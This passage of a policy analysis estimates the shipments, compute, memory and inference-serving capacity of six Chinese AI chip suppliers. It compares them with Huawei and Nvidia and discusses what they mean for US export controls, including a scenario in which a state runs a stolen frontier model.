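Competition for SMIC's production lines would ease if Huawei made more of its own chips. Patel and colleagues relay reports that factories linked to Huawei could produce more than SMIC in 2026, which would free SMIC capacity for companies such as Cambricon. As of August, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing this class of processor.

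Until it does, a small change in SMIC's priorities could affect Cambricon much more than Huawei. If SMIC moved 1,000 wafers a month from Cambricon to Huawei, Cambricon would lose 180,000 dies a year, assuming 15 working dies per wafer. That is more than half the supply JP Morgan expected Cambricon to have in 2026, while Huawei's supply would rise by only about a fifth.

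## How much serving capacity the six suppliers add

IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China from January to June 2026. Baptista and Pan of Reuters, who saw IDC's report, give market shares for Nvidia, Huawei and four of the six suppliers. The 2025 averages in the table use IDC's figures, taken from SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence* for Hygon and from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* for the rest.

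| Supplier | Share, January to June 2026 | Chips, January to June 2026 | Average half-year in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 | 406,000 |
| T-Head | 7% | 141,000 | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 80,000 | 58,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 | 41,000 |
| All others | 19% | 377,000 | 204,000 |

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 chips, two-thirds as many as Huawei. Because IDC rounded each share to a whole percentage point, the total could be from 340,000 to 420,000. Their combined shipments were about a third higher than in an average half of 2025. T-Head's shipments hardly grew, perhaps because it was moving from the 810E to the M890.

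Another IDC figure suggests a higher total. IDC classes 1.016 million of the accelerators as non-GPU and attributes 95% of them to Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. Subtracting Huawei's chips leaves 393,000 for the other three, but their market shares imply only 321,000. The gap is too large to come from rounding. The 95% may be a share of revenue rather than units, which would make it compatible with the lower count.

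IDC's figures for MetaX and Moore Threads are not public, but the companies' sales allow a rough estimate. MetaX sold about 10,000 GPUs a quarter in late 2025 and probably 23,000 to 34,000 in the third quarter of 2026, so 35,000 is a reasonable guess for the first half of 2026. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in those six months, enough for 13,000 to 26,000 cards at the prices estimated earlier. If Moore Threads sold 20,000, the six suppliers together sold about 436,000 chips, three-quarters of Huawei's total.

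That would leave more than 300,000 chips for AMD and smaller Chinese designers such as Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and Enflame. AMD shipped only about 160,000 in 2025, so IDC probably counts more MetaX and Moore Threads chips than these estimates do. Some of the smaller designers may also become important. *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports company benchmarks in which Iluvatar's next chip beats the H200 at some long-context work.

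TrendForce's forecast for 2026 is hard to compare with IDC's counts. According to Global Times, TrendForce expects shipments of high-end chips in China to grow 83% to 5 million, which implies 2.7 million in 2025. IDC counted 4 million accelerators of all kinds in 2025 and expects 19% growth in 2026, to about 4.8 million. TrendForce's 2026 figure is higher than IDC's even though it covers only high-end chips. TrendForce may expect more imports late in the year, or it may count processor dies, of which some accelerators have two. DIGITIMES (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers alone will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators, up 136%. This implies 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure for Chinese suppliers.

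### Arithmetic: a quarter to two-fifths of Huawei's

One way to compare these chips is in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. The low figures below use the conversions in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese computing power. The high figures use the higher specifications from earlier sections and assume that Hygon's chip matches the A100.

| Supplier | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents shipped, January to June 2026 |
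|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 0.15–0.20 | 21,000–28,000 |
| Cambricon | 0.26–0.31 | 26,000–31,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 0.13–0.35 | 10,000–28,000 |
| Hygon | 0.17–0.32 | 10,000–19,000 |
| MetaX | 0.24–0.30 | 8,500–10,500 |
| Moore Threads | 0.15–0.51 | 3,000–10,000 |
| Total | | 79,000–127,000 |

ChinaTalk uses the same factor for T-Head's chip as for Nvidia's H20, probably because of the industry rumour that the two are roughly equal.

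Huawei's Ascend 950DT is equivalent to 0.52 H100s. If Huawei's shipments averaged the same per chip, they totaled about 299,000 H100-equivalents, and the six suppliers added between 26 and 42% as much. IDC did not say which models it counted, so the 678,000 Nvidia chips could amount to between 101,000 H100-equivalents, if all were H20s, and 678,000, if all were H200s.

Global production is far larger. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it ships as much computing power in four to six days as the six Chinese suppliers did in six months.

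### Memory and copies of a model

The earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on sixteen chips gives a simple upper limit on decode throughput. If each of the 380,000 chips from the four suppliers in IDC's list had 96 GB of memory and read 2 TB a second, together they could hold about 24,000 copies of the model and produce about 80 million tokens a second. Including the time to reread every user's KV cache lowers the limit to about 52 million tokens a second.

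Better estimates of each chip's memory change the number of model copies only a little. The table uses assumed memory sizes of 80 GB for Cambricon's 590, 96 GB for Kunlunxin's P800 and 64 GB for MetaX's C500. Each copy uses whole eight-chip servers, and each conversation takes 5 GB of memory.

| Supplier and chip | Memory per chip | Chips per copy | Copies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head 810E | 96 GB | 16 | 8,800 | 943,000 |
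| Cambricon 590 | 80 GB | 24 | 4,200 | 767,000 |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 96 GB | 16 | 5,000 | 535,000 |
| Hygon BW1000 | 64 GB | 24 | 2,500 | 268,000 |
| MetaX C500 | 64 GB | 24 | 1,500 | 156,000 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 80 GB | 24 | 800 | 153,000 |
| Total | | | 22,800 | 2.8 million |

The chips in the table have about 37 million GB of memory in total. If Huawei's chips averaged 128 GB, the six suppliers added half as much memory as Huawei did. The six suppliers therefore matter more for decode than one would expect from their chips' arithmetic throughput.

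Memory bandwidth is less certain because most of these suppliers don't publish it. If their memory stacks are as fast as the A100's, T-Head's and Kunlunxin's chips would read 2.4 TB a second, Cambricon's 2.0 and MetaX's 1.6. With the BW1000 and S5000 at 1.6, the total for all six suppliers would be 910,000 TB a second. It would fall to 550,000 if the first four suppliers' chips reach only 1.2. Epoch AI estimates the combined bandwidth of the AI chips it tracks worldwide at 68 to 75 million TB a second, so these shipments equal about 1% of that.

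With every conversation slot full, the six suppliers' chips would produce between 43 and 70 million tokens a second.

### What is left after losses

A working service would produce much less. Moore Threads' cards reached at most half of their memory limit in the DeepSeek-R1 test. In a real run of Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 also reached only about half the throughput Epoch AI calculated for it, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Half the total is therefore a fair estimate for well-tuned software and an optimistic one for poorly ported software.

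Many of the chips also do other work. Alibaba gives model development priority for its best chips, Hygon's largest cluster runs scientific simulations, and many customers need only small models. The table's estimates are based on half the chips serving frontier-scale models, which is probably too high.

Some of the remaining chips will be idle at any moment. A second ChinaTalk article, which estimates computing power from demand, assumes that operators use 55% of the capacity of the chips they have deployed for inference.

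| Assumption added at each step | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Every chip full, no losses | 43–70 million |
| Half lost to links and software | 21–35 million |
| Half the chips on frontier-scale models | 11–17 million |
| 55% of capacity in use | 6–10 million |

The six suppliers add about 0.5 to 0.8 trillion output tokens a day, enough for 300,000 to 500,000 agents each generating 20 tokens a second around the clock. ChinaTalk also estimates that only 20% of all the AI chips in China, including those in transit or reserve, are in use at a given moment. Using 20% instead of 55% lowers the estimate to 2 to 3.5 million tokens a second, or about 0.2 to 0.3 trillion a day.

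These numbers are for chips shipped in six months. The six suppliers have sold perhaps 1.5 million accelerators in total, about three and a half times as many. Because the older ones are weaker, all of them together might produce two to three times the half-year figure.

A total also doesn't show how long each user waits. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) recommends counting only the requests that a system finishes within a set time, a measure known as goodput. Sixteen T-Head chips, each reading 2.4 TB a second, need 26 milliseconds to read the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so no user can get more than 38 tokens a second, even on an otherwise idle server. A service that promised 50 tokens a second would need more chips per copy of the model, a more compact number format or a method that produces several tokens per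 pass.

Serving capacity also depends on how much of the input is already cached. Coding agents read about 154 tokens for every token they write, according to a measurement in Moore Threads' white paper. If the chips had to process all of that input from the beginning each time, their peak arithmetic would limit output to 16 to 25 million tokens a second for a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. With 97% of the input already in cache, prefill would take about a tenth of the arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies describes a test on one eight-chip Nvidia server in which 60% of prefill work repeated text that the system had already seen, and adding shared storage for the caches increased output per chip 3.7 times.

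The model's design can matter more than any of this. If each conversation's cache took 0.5 GB instead of 5 GB, the original sixteen-chip setup could hold ten times as many conversations and produce about ten times as many tokens. The estimate of 6 to 10 million tokens a second is therefore reasonable only for models with caches about as large as the one in the example.

### Compared with what China uses

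According to 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, DeepSeek says one of its clusters handles 155 trillion tokens a day with V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models. Most of those tokens are input, so the total isn't directly comparable with the six suppliers' 0.5 to 0.8 trillion. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that input made up 98.6% of the traffic for this model at one American hosting company. In figures that DeepSeek released in December, 97.2% of the input came from a cache, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

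If DeepSeek's cluster has the same mix, its day looks like this:

| Kind of token | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Input read from cache | 148.5 trillion |
| Input the chips had to process | 4.3 trillion |
| Output | 2.2 trillion |

The output alone is 25 million tokens a second, about three times what the six suppliers' half-year of chips would produce with a trillion-parameter model after the discounts. But V4.1 Flash is much easier to serve. One Ascend 950DT produces 6,800 tokens a second with it, so about 3,700 cards could produce all the output, before any reserve for busy hours. The six suppliers' chips could probably serve a model like this to very large numbers of people, even if each chip produced a small fraction of an Ascend's output.

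ChinaTalk's estimate of national demand now seems too low. It puts China's inference work at 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, each handling about 0.8 million tokens an hour, for a total of 4.6 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's cluster alone now appears to process or produce 6.5 trillion a day, excluding cached input.

Token totals that are mostly input are a poor guide to how many chips a country needs. HK01 reports that Chinese models handled 166 trillion tokens in the last week of November on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 11.9 times the total for American models. Some of those requests may have gone to chips outside China, because developers can download many Chinese models and run them anywhere, as the American host does with DeepSeek's.

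### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's index, introduced by Li, compares chips by how many agent requests each can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of cached history and adds about 1,000 new tokens, which favours chips with a lot of fast memory and good links. The index does not account for software quality.

By this measure, one GB300 equals 8 H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, or about 25 H100s, according to Nexithon Technologies. An H200 must therefore be worth about three H100s. Both have the same peak arithmetic, but the H200 has more capacity because its memory is larger and faster. The GB300's peak 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times the H100's, but the links between chips also add to its capacity. In a group of 72, it has 1.9 times the capacity of a similar chip in a group of eight.

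The six suppliers' older chips have about as much memory as the H100 but less bandwidth, and most run in small groups. If each equalled an H100 on the index, the 436,000 chips from the first half of 2026 would match about 17,000 GB300s, or 242 racks of 72. The conventional count, which uses peak arithmetic, would put them at 32,000 to 51,000 GB300s. That count may overstate their capacity for long agent sessions by a factor of two or three, though it is more accurate for short chats. T-Head's M890 should score much higher on the index because it has 144 GB of memory and runs in groups of 64.

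The gap is likely to widen, because Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, worldwide capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the total and Google's newest TPU another 14%, leaving 13% for every other chip in the data, including Huawei's. Most of the six suppliers may not be in the data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes Epoch AI's sales data, listed only Amazon, AMD, Huawei, Nvidia and Google. Epoch AI has since included Cambricon's 590 in a study of performance per dollar.

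### Huawei, imports and rented chips

ChinaTalk's first article adds up all the computing power that Chinese companies own or can rent. It counts about 1.05 million chips from the six suppliers, though some of the counts stop at mid-2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| The six suppliers | 177,000 | Not given separately |
| Huawei | 701,000 | Not given separately |
| Enflame, Iluvatar and Biren | 27,000 | Not given separately |
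| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The six suppliers provide about 6% of the total. Their real share was probably somewhat higher by mid-2026, because the table misses many recent chips. Alibaba alone had shipped 560,000 chips by May, compared with the 470,000 that ChinaTalk counted.

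ChinaTalk's demand-side article also estimates 2.8 million, but the agreement is weak support because the figure depends heavily on one assumption. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs 558,000 H100-equivalents for inference and training, then divides by 20%, the assumed share of the national fleet in use. Using 10% would give 5.6 million and using 30% would give 1.9 million, and both percentages are within ChinaTalk's own range.

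Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a better check on the capacity inside China. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rented chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes foreign capacity that Chinese customers rent.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. If the world has the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk cites, the United States has about 14 million, roughly 80 times as many as the six suppliers had sold. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4%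 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the six stay at 26 to 42% of Huawei's level, they will produce less than 2% as much as Nvidia.

Raw totals understate the H20's importance for serving. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which it counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Their combined memory bandwidth is about 6 million TB a second. That is at least six times the bandwidth of everything the six suppliers shipped in the first half of 2026, and probably two to three times that of all the accelerators they have ever sold. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 still provide more decode capacity than all six Chinese product lines.

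### Do the six change the picture?

The best argument that the six suppliers add substantial capacity is based on China's needs. At 55% utilization, the chips in ChinaTalk's count would provide about 97,000 H100-equivalents of continuous work, or two-fifths of its estimate of the country's inference demand. A supplier can be tiny compared with Nvidia and still handle much of the traffic from Chinese chatbots and office software. Demand has grown enormously since that estimate, but chips that were good enough for ordinary chat a year ago are still useful for it.

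These chips can also free better ones for training. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs a dedicated training pool of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than the six suppliers' 177,000. When Siyuan or Kunlun chips take over serving requests from H100s or H800s, those Nvidia chips can be used for training. This matters because China had to roll back demands that companies train on domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The gain is smaller if the Chinese chips replace H20s, which compute too slowly to help much with training.

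Having six designs protects China against a serious fault in one of them or bad decisions by a single company, but it gives little protection against shortages, because most of the suppliers need the same SMIC process and all need scarce memory. MetaX is a partial exception because it uses an older process.

Because decode capacity depends on memory, how much the six suppliers add to China's total depends on whether Huawei could have used their memory instead. A stack of HBM can deliver about the same bandwidth beside a Huawei processor as beside a Cambricon one. If Huawei could have bought and used all the memory that went to the six, they add almost nothing to China's decode capacity, and Huawei would have got more arithmetic out of the same stacks.

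But Huawei could not have used all of it. T-Head and Kunlunxin probably bought much of their memory before the rules tightened, when Huawei was not short of it. Huawei also depends on limited packaging capacity, and its competitors have paid for packaging lines and software that Huawei did not have to build. The net addition is probably well over half of the gross figure for the chips already in service. It will shrink if nearly all new memory comes from CXMT and several buyers compete for every stack.

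Weak chips can still be worth using for serving. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that even Huawei's 950DT earns only about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's chip in DeepSeek's service, yet DeepSeek still uses it. The newspaper notes that outsiders cannot compare profits without knowing what the chips and electricity cost. No comparable production figures exist for the six suppliers. The serving code that DeepSeek released supports Nvidia's and Huawei's chips but none of theirs, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

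Critics also point to scattered ownership. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists inefficient allocation of chips among companies as a wasteful feature of Chinese AI policy. This criticism applies most to MetaX's and Hygon's sales to regional centres and public bodies. Alibaba and Baidu hold large numbers of their own chips, and ByteDance accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders in late 2025, so three companies may control most of the capacity. The government is also building a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres. Pooling would help with separate requests, which can go to any centre with a working copy of the model.

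Operators could divide the work as DeepSeek does, running prefill on ordinary eight-card machines and decode on supernodes of 64 to 128 cards. Most chips the six suppliers have sold would suit prefill. Only the newer systems, such as T-Head's M890 racks and Kunlunxin's Tianchi, suit decode well.

On balance, the six suppliers noticeably improve China's ability to serve small and medium-sized models, and provide a useful but minor share of its capacity for the largest ones. Counting arithmetic and memory together, they add perhaps a third to a half as much capacity as Huawei. That could change in 2027 if T-Head can make the M890 and V900 in quantities similar to the 810E's.

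### What follows for export controls

American controls on finished chips hold back training more than serving. For serving, China depends heavily on chips it could buy legally, above all the H20. US officials had limited arithmetic speed, so Nvidia designed the H20 with weak arithmetic and fast memory. Another rule that limited arithmetic would leave the same gap. Beijing reportedly considered admitting fewer than 200,000 H200s, but even those could add as much as 960,000 TB a second of memory bandwidth, more than all six suppliers added in half a year.

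The controls on memory matter most to the suppliers. A million extra 16 GB stacks would equip about 167,000 accelerators like the 810E before packaging losses, more than T-Head shipped from January to June. Relaxing the memory rules would therefore help all six suppliers, as well as Huawei. Stricter rules on finished chips would also help the suppliers' business, since Chinese buyers would have fewer alternatives.

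The largest source in ChinaTalk's table is chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow, according to Epoch AI. If Washington banned such rentals, China would lose access to roughly a million H100-equivalents. The six suppliers would need more than four years to produce that much capacity, even at the higher estimate of their output for the first half of 2026. Their chips would become more valuable, but they couldn't soon replace most of the loss.

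### A state with a copied frontier model

Rented chips are much less useful to a government that holds a stolen model. The owner of a foreign data centre could discover what was running there, hand over records or cut off the service. The government would want machines on its own territory, which makes domestic and smuggled chips relatively more important.

If the copied model has 10 trillion parameters and engineers can store each one in half a byte without making its answers worse, a supernode of 64 M890s could hold it. Ten thousand M890s would make 156 of these supernodes. Together they could run about 131,000 conversations at once, using 5 GB of memory each, or 13,000 long agent sessions, using 50 GB each.

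Ten thousand chips is about 2% of what the six suppliers shipped in half a year. Export controls therefore can't stop a determined government from using such a model for intelligence work, cyber operations or weapons research once its engineers get it running. The controls probably couldn't stop this even if none of the six suppliers existed, because Huawei's chips and smuggled Nvidia chips would be enough. The six give the government backup options and let it take a few thousand better chips from commercial users with less disruption.

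Offering the model to the public would be much harder. If 100 million people used it and 1% of them were active at a given moment, the service would have to hold a million conversations. At 5 GB each, that would take about 76,000 M890s, roughly half the number of chips T-Head shipped in the first half of 2026. At 50 GB each, it would take about 760,000, more than all the Zhenwu chips Alibaba had shipped by May.
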